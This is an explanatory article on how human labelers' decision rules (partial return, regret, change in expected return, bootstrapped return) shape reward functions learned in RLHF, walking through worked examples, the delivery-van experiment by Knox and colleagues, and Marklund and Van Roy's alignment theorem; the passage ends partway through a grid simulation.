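# How different labelers decide: mixed decision rules in a single preference dataset

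## Preference labels and three ways of judging

Each entry in a preference dataset holds two items, such as two video clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and a person's choice between them. Engineers use these datasets to train AI systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula. This family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually has two steps. Engineers first estimate a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour by how much it is worth to a person. They then train the system to maximise the total reward.

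Labelers compare two items and record a choice. Estimating the reward function from these choices requires an assumption about how people make them. A labeler who compares two clips of a robot may add up the good and bad things that happen in each clip. She may instead ask which clip shows better decisions, or which one leaves the robot with better prospects. The quantity she compares is her decision rule, and most work on RLHF assumes that every labeler has the same one. But labelers in a single dataset may follow different rules, and a reward function estimated under one rule may then not match what some of them want.

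### How labels become a reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for such datasets. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. For each pair, they chose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", taking three to five seconds on average. With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the true reward.

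The contractor watched clips, which the computer stored as segments, or short sequences of states and actions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position of every joint, and an action is what the robot does next. Each entry in the dataset was a triple $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)$ of two segments and a label. The label $\mu$ put all its weight on the segment that the contractor preferred, or half on each after a tie. The researchers left out any pair for which the contractor answered "can't tell". No entry contained a reward, since the aim was to estimate the reward from the labels.

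Chatbot datasets have the same structure, with a user's prompt in place of the starting state and a written answer in place of the behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the labeler preferred this second answer. The label doesn't record why. The labeler may have chosen it for the correct name, the caution or the length.

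PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which describes these two datasets, reports that few datasets have both several labelers per item and a record of who gave each label. Without that record, one person's habits can't be separated from the average.

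To get from labels to rewards, researchers need a choice model, which is a formula for the probability of each choice. The standard one is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Suppose a labeler gives each segment a score $u(\sigma)$. She then chooses $\sigma_1$ over $\sigma_2$ with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(\sigma_1)-u(\sigma_2))}}.$$

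Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The probability that a labeler picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level (Liu et al.). If all of a labeler's scores double, her choices become more predictable, but the formula can't distinguish whether she cares more or makes fewer mistakes.

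Researchers fit the model by maximum likelihood. They take a candidate reward function $\hat r$, compute the probability of each choice in the dataset under it, and search for the candidate that makes the whole set of choices most probable. In practice a computer minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which machine-learning researchers call the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2\mid\hat r)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1\mid\hat r)\Big].$$

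If 73 of 100 labelers prefer one segment to another, and the scores can take any value, the best fit scores the first segment higher than the second by $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. A real reward function, usually a neural network, has to fit thousands of pairs at once, so it will be slightly off on many of them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as the binary logit model familiar to economists, with segments as the alternatives. Researchers usually fit a pooled model, meaning one choice model with one reward function for all labelers. According to the survey, pooling many people's comparisons yields a single score that depends on how researchers sampled the comparisons, which choice model they assumed and which loss they minimised, rather than a neutral "human preference".

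### What the score might be

The logistic formula does not specify the score $u$. The candidate scores differ in how much they include beyond the segment itself, and defining them requires the concept of optimal value. At each step $t$ of a segment, the labeler's reward function assigns a reward $r_t$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ of a state $s$ is the total future reward expected from acting as well as possible from that state onward. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals $V^*(s)$ if $a$ is the best action and is lower otherwise. In the tasks below, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. A task ends in a terminal state, which has value 0 because no more reward can follow.

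Take a segment of $T$ steps that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t.$$

A labeler who judges by partial return ignores where the segment began and ended. Christiano and colleagues came close to asking for this when they told contractors to select the clip in which better things happen and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they also told contractors not to worry about how the player got into its situation. Partial return remains the default. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) say in *SP3O* that most of the literature assumes it, and *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on preference-based reinforcement learning, describes the same recipe of summed reward, logistic choice and cross-entropy loss.

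Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Each term is 0 if the action was the best one available and positive otherwise. Less regret is better, so the score is $u=-\text{regret}$. Luck doesn't affect the score, because $Q^*$ averages over everything that could have followed the action. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models.

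Between them lies the change in expected return, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat as a rule in its own right:

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma)=\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big)-V^*(s_0).$$

Under this rule, the labeler judges a segment by the reward collected during it plus the change in optimal value from its starting state to its final state. Good and bad luck both affect the total. Another expected-outcome rule, the bootstrapped return, uses the labeler's own estimate of the final state's value instead of the optimal value and leaves out the starting state.

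Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends before it does. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. A labeler who adds up the rewards in each clip prefers the first, because only the scrape incurs a penalty during the clip. A labeler who judges by regret or by the change in expected return prefers the second.

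The rules also differ in what a labeler has to know. To judge by partial return, she needs only an opinion about what she sees. Assmus and colleagues object that to judge by regret, she needs to know how the environment works and what the best way to act in it would have been, which is a lot to expect in a complicated task. Their own rule adds the rewards in the segment to an estimate of how the policy on screen (the system's current way of acting) will do from there on. She needs to know less to apply this rule, since the clip gives her some idea of how the policy behaves. Knox and colleagues concede that their regret model assumes people can recognize optimal behaviour, and that this will hold less often where people lack expertise.

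### When the rules agree

In many tasks a labeler would make the same choices under two of these rules, or under all three. Suppose transitions are deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Then $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$, and the regret of a segment becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-r_t-V^*(s_{t+1})\big]=V^*(s_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t-V^*(s_T).$$

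Each value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the change in expected return with its sign reversed. Since a labeler prefers low regret and high expected return, the two rules give identical choice probabilities.

Suppose also that both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states. The starting values are equal and cancel, and the final values are 0. The comparison then depends only on the rewards, so all three rules give the same result.

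Comparing two answers to a single prompt fits this description well, since both start from the same prompt and each ends the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore say that the rules are effectively equivalent in most RLHF for language models, which concerns single-step decisions. The differences return when people judge unfinished work. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that a person who reads half of a chain of reasoning imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. They base this claim on findings from cognitive psychology about how people simulate outcomes and imagine alternatives, and so they base their training method on regret.

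### Two worked pairs

Two small examples show where the rules part. In both, the labeler's reward function is given, so that only the rule can vary.

In pair A, the task is to walk to a goal four steps away. Each step has a reward of −1, and the task ends on arrival. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so a labeler who judges by partial return picks each with probability 0.5. The optimal value at the start is −4, because the shortest path takes four steps. After two steps towards the goal, the value is −2, and the change in expected return is $(-2-2)+4=0$. After two steps away, the goal is six steps away, and the change is $(-2-6)+4=-4$. Regret leads to the same preference. Each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, because it adds a step and requires another to undo it, so the total regret for that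 segment is 4. A labeler who judges by regret or by the change in expected return therefore has a 0.98 probability of picking the segment that approaches the goal.

The numbers match an example in a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). Knox and colleagues suspected that their readers would also prefer the optimal segment.

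Pair B involves a choice between a safe option and a gamble, and either choice ends the task. The safe option yields 0. The gamble yields 20 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so it averages $0.1\times 20-0.9\times 1=1.1$ and is the better decision. The labeler compares the safe option with a gamble that lost, yielding −1.

A labeler who judges by partial return scores the lost gamble −1 and the safe option 0. If she judges by the change in expected return, she subtracts the starting value of 1.1 from both, which gives −2.1 and −1.1. The safe option leads by one point under both rules, so she chooses the lost gamble with probability 0.27. If she judges by regret, the lost gamble ranks higher because it was the best action available and has a regret of 0, whereas the safe option gave up 1.1 in expected reward. She then chooses the lost gamble with probability 0.75.

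| Decision rule | Pair A: towards goal | Pair A: away from goal | Chance of choosing "towards" | Pair B: lost gamble | Pair B: safe option | Chance of choosing lost gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 | 0.98 | −2.1 | −1.1 | 0.27 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

Each pair breaks a different condition for agreement. In pair A, every move is deterministic, but the segments stop before the goal. In pair B, the segments share a start and run to the end, but the gamble's result is random.

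If the gamble had won, a labeler who judges by partial return or by the change in expected return would choose it almost every time, because it would lead by 20 points. A labeler who judges by regret would still choose it with probability 0.75, because the decision was the same. If the prize were 5 instead of 20, the gamble would be worth −0.4 on average. The probability of choosing the lost gamble would then fall from 0.75 to 0.40 under regret and stay at 0.27 under the other two rules.

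Pair B follows a task from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, in which a safe action pays 0 and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal odds. The verdicts are reversed in their lottery example, where a winning ticket has a high partial return although buying it was a poor decision. They suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the labeling interface can influence which way they choose.

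### Why two labelers disagree

Different decision rules are only one reason two people may label the same pair differently. The two may also have different values or beliefs, or one of them may have made a careless mistake.

Differences in values are the most familiar case. Two labelers might compare clips of a household robot that carries a tray quickly and spills a little in one, and carries it slowly and spills nothing in the other. One labeler hates stains and the other hates waiting. Both add up the reward for what happened in each clip, so they use the same rule with different reward functions. This is value heterogeneity, known as taste heterogeneity in research on consumer choice.

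People with the same values can prefer different things because they hold different beliefs about how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. It can make a short move to the left or a longer move that seems to bring it closer to the treasure. A labeler who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers the longer move, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers to go left. Both labelers judge the moves by where the robot will end up.

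Noise covers slips and wavering, such as when a labeler presses the wrong key, or finds two clips nearly equal and answers differently on different days. The logistic model allows for noise, but its chance of error approaches zero as the lead grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make errors at a constant rate even on easy pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random. In pair A, that would lower the 0.98 to 0.93. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether noise comes from a distinct group of careless labelers, whom researchers could remove. It used PluriHarms, a dataset with several judgements from each person, and compared each labeler's inconsistency with what random answers would produce. Most labelers did better than random, and inconsistency varied by degree across the whole population, with no split into reliable and unreliable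 groups.

Labelers can also differ in their decision rule. Two labelers looking at pair B both want as much money as possible and know the odds. One says the gambler lost a coin and would have been better off playing safe. The other says the gamble was a good bet and anyone sensible would take it again. They give opposite labels even though they agree on the facts and the worth of each outcome. This is rule heterogeneity, which some researchers model by sorting labelers into hidden groups, or latent classes.

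*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides labeler disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes and poor task design, and signal, which comes from people's own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the labeler, and classifies the variation from each as systematic or random. Decision rules are hard to place in either scheme. A decision rule is systematic, so it counts as signal, but it reveals how a person judges and little about what she wants. The rule can also depend on the task as much as on the labeler, since an instruction to look only at events in the clip may change the rule for everybody.

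When labels on a pair split evenly, everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may firmly prefer one item and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but everyone had to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many labels there are. An option to abstain would show how many people have no preference. Asking each person the same question twice would show how much of the disagreement is lasting, measured by how much more often different people contradict each other than one person contradicts herself.

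Suppose half the labelers judge Pair B by partial return and half by regret. They choose the lost gamble with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.75, respectively, which average to 0.51, so the pair looks like a toss-up in an anonymous dataset. Two different labelers would contradict each other 50% of the time. One labeler who answered twice, without relying on her memory of the first answer, would contradict herself 38% of the time. The 12-point gap proves that the labelers differ in some lasting way, but not how they differ, because differences in values or in beliefs could produce the same gap.

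## One rule for everyone: immediate reward or regret

Most researchers set such differences aside and assume that all labelers compare partial returns, treating disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. This assumption is appealing largely because partial return is easier to compute than regret. To score a segment by partial return, a computer adds up the candidate rewards inside it. To score it by regret, the computer also needs the optimal value of every state along the way, and those values change whenever the candidate reward function changes. In principle, it has to solve the whole task again at each step of the search. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this simplicity, and the amount of research that already builds on partial return, as reasons it remains attractive.

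Knox and colleagues also fit one rule to everyone, but argue that the rule should be regret. Their 2022 paper supports this with an experiment on human labelers and a set of proofs.

### Labelers who differ only in consistency

A single rule doesn't require all labelers to be equally careful. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, give each labeler $k$ a precision $\lambda_k$, a positive number that is higher for more consistent people. In the logistic version of their model, labeler $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

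$$P_k(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_k(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

All labelers share the scores $u$. If one item scores 1 point higher than the other, a labeler with precision 2 chooses it with probability 0.88, and one with precision 0.5 chooses it with probability 0.62.

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues start with every score at 0 and every precision at 1. They adjust the scores to make the observed choices more probable, then do the same with the precisions, and repeat until neither changes. They also keep the average score at 0. They can hold the average precision at 1 as well, because doubling all the scores and halving all the precisions would leave every probability unchanged. The method needs a record of who gave each label.

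The benefit is that consistent labelers get more influence over the scores. Xie and colleagues prove that their estimates have lower variance in large samples than those from a model that assumes equal noise, if labelers differ in precision. In one of their examples, couriers judge how hard delivery routes are. The researchers attribute disagreement between couriers to expertise, and think it better to give novices' answers less weight than to discard them.

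The proof assumes that all the labels come from a single set of scores. Since precision is always positive, a labeler can be erratic but is never more likely to choose the lower-scored option. Pair B in the previous section breaks the assumption of a single set of scores, because a labeler who judges by partial return usually rejects the lost gamble and one who judges by regret usually chooses it. If most labelers judged by partial return, the model would assign a lower precision to those who judged by regret, as if they were careless, however consistent they were.

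### Why the choice matters less for chatbots

When people compare two complete answers to a prompt and nothing follows, all the rules give the same result. In a conversation, the rules can give different results because each reply leads to further prompts and replies. Engineers ask labelers to compare single replies, then train the chatbot to produce the reply with the highest learned score, as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues showed that this procedure follows from either the partial return rule or the regret rule, although partial return needs an extra assumption.

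Let $s$ be the conversation so far and $a$ a possible reply. When labelers compare single replies, both rules lead to the logistic model, with a score $g(s,a)$ for each reply. Under partial return, $g(s,a)$ is the reward for the reply. Under regret, it is the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is the negative of the reply's regret. The procedure for fitting $g$ to the labels is the same in both cases, so the rules differ only in what the fitted scores mean and how one should use them.

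If $g$ is a reward, the best reply is the one that maximises

$$g(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the conversation after the user's next message. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay. Engineers who simply pick the reply with the highest $g$ leave out the second term. To derive their procedure from partial return, one has to set $\gamma=0$, so that nothing later in the conversation counts. If $g$ is an advantage, no such assumption is necessary. The best reply has an advantage of 0 and every worse reply has a negative one, so the highest $g$ marks the best reply for any discount factor.

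On this basis, Knox (2023) hypothesizes in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* that labelers judge by regret, that engineers unknowingly apply the matching model, and that this match is part of why fine-tuning works. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues describe the engineers as learning an advantage function and mistaking it for reward. The derivation shows that the procedure would be justified if labelers judged by regret, but it gives no evidence that chatbot labelers do. In *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, an honors thesis on the same research, Hatgis-Kessell concedes that the researchers had no access to the preference datasets behind the chatbots they reinterpret.

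Labelers who compare replies in the middle of a conversation can disagree because they use different decision rules. Suppose a user asks a vague question about tax. One reply guesses what the user meant, and another asks for the missing detail. A labeler who looks only at the reply may prefer the guess because it contains some information. A labeler who judges by regret may prefer the question because it leads to a better answer on the next turn. Engineers would process both labels in the same way.

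The procedures also differ when labelers compare stretches of several replies. With a discount factor of 0, partial return counts only the first reply in each stretch, which Knox calls nonsensical. Regret counts the quality of every reply.

### The delivery experiment

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the game. Every other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin on a square adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins never disappear, but driving over one repeatedly can at best cancel the penalty for moving. The plan with the highest total reward from every square is to go to the destination.

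The researchers recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them the rewards as dollar amounts. Subjects played practice maps that each introduced one or two features of the game, then played two rounds on the map used in the study. Since everyone learned the same rewards and goal, differences in values should have had little effect on the labels. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

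The researchers also excluded 93 of the 143 subjects. They dropped 58 for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the game, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The remaining 50 subjects had given 1,812 preferences on 1,245 different pairs. These subjects understood the game best, and may have been better than most people at recognising a good decision. But the researchers had designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, which made it harder for anyone to judge by regret.

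Knox and colleagues first tested how well each rule predicted the subjects' choices, given the true rewards. They fitted only a scaling factor and measured the average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the subjects' actual answers.

| Choice model | Test loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
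|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Weighted blend | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts the choices better than partial return, but neither explains most of the variation. The size of regret's advantage depends on which pairs were used, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the two rules disagree. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve the fit of any model.

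The blend scores a segment by a weighted sum of its partial return, the optimal value of its starting state and the optimal value of its final state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, and regret to weights of 1, −1 and 1. The best-fitting weights were 1, −0.53 and 0.94. Subjects therefore seem to have weighted a segment's final state almost as heavily as the rewards inside it, but its starting state only about half as heavily as regret requires.

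Knox and colleagues also separately analyzed pairs whose segments differed in partial return by exactly 1 and by exactly 2. Within each group, subjects tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position had improved more, as measured by the change in optimal value. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, with p-values below 0.0001. Adding up rewards alone would not explain this pattern.

The result is strong evidence that partial return alone doesn't explain the subjects' preferences, but it can't distinguish regret from the change in expected return. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, the two give the same predictions because every move in the game is deterministic. The subjects may have been judging either the driver's decisions or the van's prospects.

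### Learning to drive from the labels

A choice model is meant to recover the rewards, so Knox and colleagues next hid the true rewards and tried to estimate them from the labels. Computing exact regret for every candidate reward function would have been slow, so they worked out in advance how about 70 ready-made policies would behave and used the best of these under each candidate as a stand-in for optimal driving. They left out any policy that was optimal for the true rewards, because an engineer with a real task would be unlikely to have one.

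They divided the 1,812 preferences at random into equal parts, estimated a reward function from each part under each rule, computed the best policy for it and scored that policy by the true rewards. Random driving scores 0, optimal driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. With about 180 labels or more, both rules always produced near-optimal driving, though scores under regret were usually slightly higher. With 18 to 90 labels, regret produced near-optimal driving more often, and the advantage was statistically significant except with 18 labels (p = 0.08).

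To check whether the learned rewards also work on other maps, Knox and colleagues tested them on 100 new maps with the same rewards but different layouts. Regret did better than partial return with some amounts of data and about equally well with others. The differences were largest with about 90 and 360 labels, where partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as regret.

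On this task, the choice of rule matters most when labels are scarce. An engineer with a large and varied dataset could use partial return and still get a van that drives well.

### What perfect data would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask which rule an engineer should want labelers to follow. Their definition of identifiability assumes unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments, all generated by one rule. That rule's choice model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits the labels has the same optimal policies as the true reward function, even if its rewards differ from the true ones.

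They prove that regret meets this standard. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function reproduces every choice probability, and therefore the ranking of segments from least regret to most. The top segments have zero regret, which is possible only if every action in them is optimal. These segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, which is enough to construct the optimal policies. The proof requires only that labelers choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal. The result holds for both noisy and noise-free labels.

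Partial return can fail in three settings: when labels have no noise, when tasks vary in length, and when segments last a single step.

The case without noise uses the task behind pair B, where a safe action pays 0 and a gamble either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal odds. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth $0.5\times 11-0.5\times 10=0.5$ on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. Each labeled segment shows a win, a loss or the safe option.

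| Prize | Average value of gamble | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | Gamble | Win, safe, loss | Win and loss tie, then safe |
| 9 | −0.5 | Safe | Win, safe, loss | Safe, then win and loss tie |

Labelers who judge by partial return rank the segments identically in both versions. A reward function with a prize of 9 therefore fits their labels perfectly even when the true prize is 11. A system trained on it would play safe when it should gamble, and more labels wouldn't fix this. Labelers who judge by regret change their ranking when the best action changes. With a prize of 11, both outcomes of the gamble have a regret of 0 and the safe option has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, both outcomes of the gamble have a regret of 0.5 and the safe option has a regret of 0.

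If labelers judge by partial return with logistic noise, an engineer could in theory infer the size of the prize from how often they make mistakes. A labeler would choose the safe option over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. The engineer would have to rely on these very rare mistakes and know the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch".

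They simulated similar gambles on small grids with one safe square worth 50 and risky squares that paid one of two amounts with equal odds. Each grid had 3,000 simulated labels. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour on all ten grids under each of four sets of payoffs. When a risky square paid either 1,000 or −50, partial return failed on all ten grids, with or without noise. When it paid either 100 or −1,000, partial return failed on all ten without noise but succeeded on all ten with noise.

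The change in expected return has the same weakness as partial return in these gambles, because it also depends on luck. The delivery experiment supports regret and the change in expected return equally. The argument from gambles favours regret alone, but Knox and colleagues have no human labels from a game of chance to test it.

When tasks vary in length, preferences based on partial return may not reveal the goal, even if labels are noisy. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the partial return of all three-step segments by the same amount, so no choice probability changes, but it can reverse the goal. If each step has a reward of -1, the best policy is to reach the destination quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes each reward 1, so the best policy is to keep driving forever. Regret doesn't have this problem, because a change in the best action also changes which segments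 have a regret of 0.

This happened in the delivery experiment. The first 1,437 labels came from pairs in which both segments contained the same number of moves before any ending. With these labels alone, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the policy learned with regret scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues then collected more labels to help partial return, including some for pairs with segments that ended early. They also set the reward after an ending to 0, so that the rewards could no longer all shift together. Without the early-ending segments, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. Its good results on the full dataset therefore depend on this repair, which also assumes that labelers place no value on the time after a task. That may be wrong if finishing frees the van for another job.

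With single-step segments, preferences based on partial return can't be used to infer the labeler's discount factor. The only reward in the segment arrives immediately, so it has the same weight whether the labeler is patient or impatient. Two people could give identical labels and still want different policies, because one cares more about the future. Engineers fill in this missing information by setting $\gamma=0$ when they derive chatbot training from partial return.

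All these proofs assume that labelers already follow the given rule. They show that labels based on regret would be more useful, but fitting a regret model to someone who judges by partial return doesn't add the missing information to her labels, and may even do harm. In simulations on 100 random maps, Knox and colleagues found that using partial return to learn from regret-based labels worked better than using regret to learn from labels based on partial return. They don't find this worrying, since people don't appear to judge by partial return. Their answer depends on how strong the evidence is that this holds for individual labelers as well as for the group.

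### Does each person use regret?

A better average fit across 50 people doesn't show that each of them used regret. Suppose that 30 subjects judge by regret and 20 by partial return, and that the two rules favour the same segment on half of the pairs and opposite segments on the other half. Each rule always scores its preferred segment 2 points higher, so each subject follows her own rule 88% of the time. Fitting each rule to everyone's labels, with a single scaling factor, gives a loss of 0.58 for regret and 0.65 for partial return. Regret fits better by a slightly larger margin than in the real experiment, although 20 of the 50 subjects never used it.

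The real subjects may not have been divided in this way. If they had all judged by regret with a lot of noise, the averages could look similar on another selection of pairs. The weights in the blended model are also ambiguous. Every subject may have given the starting state about half the weight that regret requires, or some may have given it full weight while others ignored it.

Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing the rules separately for each subject. Neither the 2022 paper nor its appendices contain such an analysis. The losses and correlations pool all 50 people, and the smaller training sets are random selections of labels, not grouped by person. Hatgis-Kessell's thesis reports the same pooled losses, also without a breakdown by subject. Knox and colleagues write that they expect people to deviate from any simple model, and they call the idea that many people's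 preferences can simply be combined a "convenient-but-flawed assumption".

The public version of the dataset is in the Texas Data Repository. Knox and colleagues used the workers' Mechanical Turk IDs only to match preferences with quiz results, then deleted them. The answers could still be analysed by subject if the files contained an anonymous code for each person. Many subjects would probably remain unclassified, though, because each gave only about 36 usable answers. At the average difference between the two losses, 36 answers favour regret over partial return by odds of about five to one.

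## One general rule, with labelers who hold different beliefs

Labelers who don't all judge by regret may still share a broader rule. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards plus their own estimate of the rewards that will follow. If this is right, some of what looks like a mixture of rules is one rule applied by people with different beliefs.

### Reward plus a forecast

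The score in this model is the bootstrapped return:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V(s_T).$$

The sum is the partial return. $V(s_T)$ is the future reward that the labeler expects from the final state. It has no star because it needn't be the optimal value, and it may rest on a wrong idea of how the environment works. A labeler who compares chess segments and cares only about winning may prefer the segment in which her side captures the queen, because the capture raises $V$ even though it earns no reward itself.

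Regret also depends on what the labeler believes, but an engineer who fits a regret model has to assume those beliefs are correct. In the treasure example from the first section, suppose a labeler wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, and so prefers to move left. An engineer who knows there is a wall on the left, and assumes she does too, can explain her choice only by placing a large reward on that side. With a bootstrapped model, the engineer can explain her choice by a high $V$ on the left and keep the reward at the treasure.

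Partial return is the special case in which $V$ is 0 everywhere, as if no reward followed the clip. The change in expected return also subtracts the value of the starting state, so it isn't a special case. The subjects in the delivery experiment seemed to fall about halfway between these two rules. Marklund and Van Roy note that their model could include a term for the starting state, which would make it more general.

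### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that goals can in principle be separated from beliefs using a set of choices, if two axioms hold. This seems difficult because goals and beliefs both affect every label.

The first axiom is that a reward function captures the labeler's goals. Given two possible futures, each of which may involve chance, she prefers the one with more expected reward in the long run. The second axiom is that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the combination of that segment and the future she expects to follow it. Her expectations come from her beliefs about how the system will act and how the environment will respond. These beliefs can be wrong, but they must imply that the effects of any one segment eventually fade.

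By the alignment theorem, some reward function $r$ and value function $V$ together reproduce all of the labeler's preferences between segments. In any such pair, $r$ ranks possible futures as she does, so her mistakes about the environment end up in $V$.

Pairs of segments that end in the same state show roughly why this works. The final values cancel, so her choice depends only on the rewards inside the segments. Once those rewards are known, pairs with different endings reveal $V$. Her beliefs can still affect $r$, but only by shifting every reward by the same constant, which depends on the average reward she expects per step. The shift is harmless if the task runs forever, or if the same shift applies to the time after the task ends. Otherwise it can reverse the goal, as a constant shift did in the delivery experiment.

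A labeler who judges by partial return technically violates the second axiom. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state gives −1. She prefers a segment that spends one step in the good state and ends in the bad one, with a return of 1, to a zero-step segment that starts and ends in the good state, with a return of 0. Anyone who considered future rewards would disagree. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this violation by adding a fictitious state where nothing more happens and assuming she imagines that every segment leads there, so the theorem covers her too.

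The theorem is compatible with the proof by Knox and colleagues that noise-free labels based on partial return can't always reveal the best action, because the two results assume different segments. In Knox and colleagues' even-odds gamble, where a loss returns −10, each segment shows one attempt. Marklund and Van Roy allow segments of any length, so one segment can show many attempts. Twenty gambles with ten wins return 10 in total if the prize is 11 and −10 if it is 9, while twenty safe actions return 0. A labeler who compares these two segments reveals whether the gamble is worthwhile. Real labelers watch clips of a second or two, so engineers would usually have to rely on the exact form of the noise instead.

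### Two labelers on a grid

To test the method with limited data, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two labelers who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. That corner has a reward of 1 and every other square has 0. Both labelers expect the robot to get one move closer to the goal 90% of the time and to stay put otherwise. One knows the walls are solid, but the other thinks a robot that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the opposite side, so she puts a high value on all the corners.

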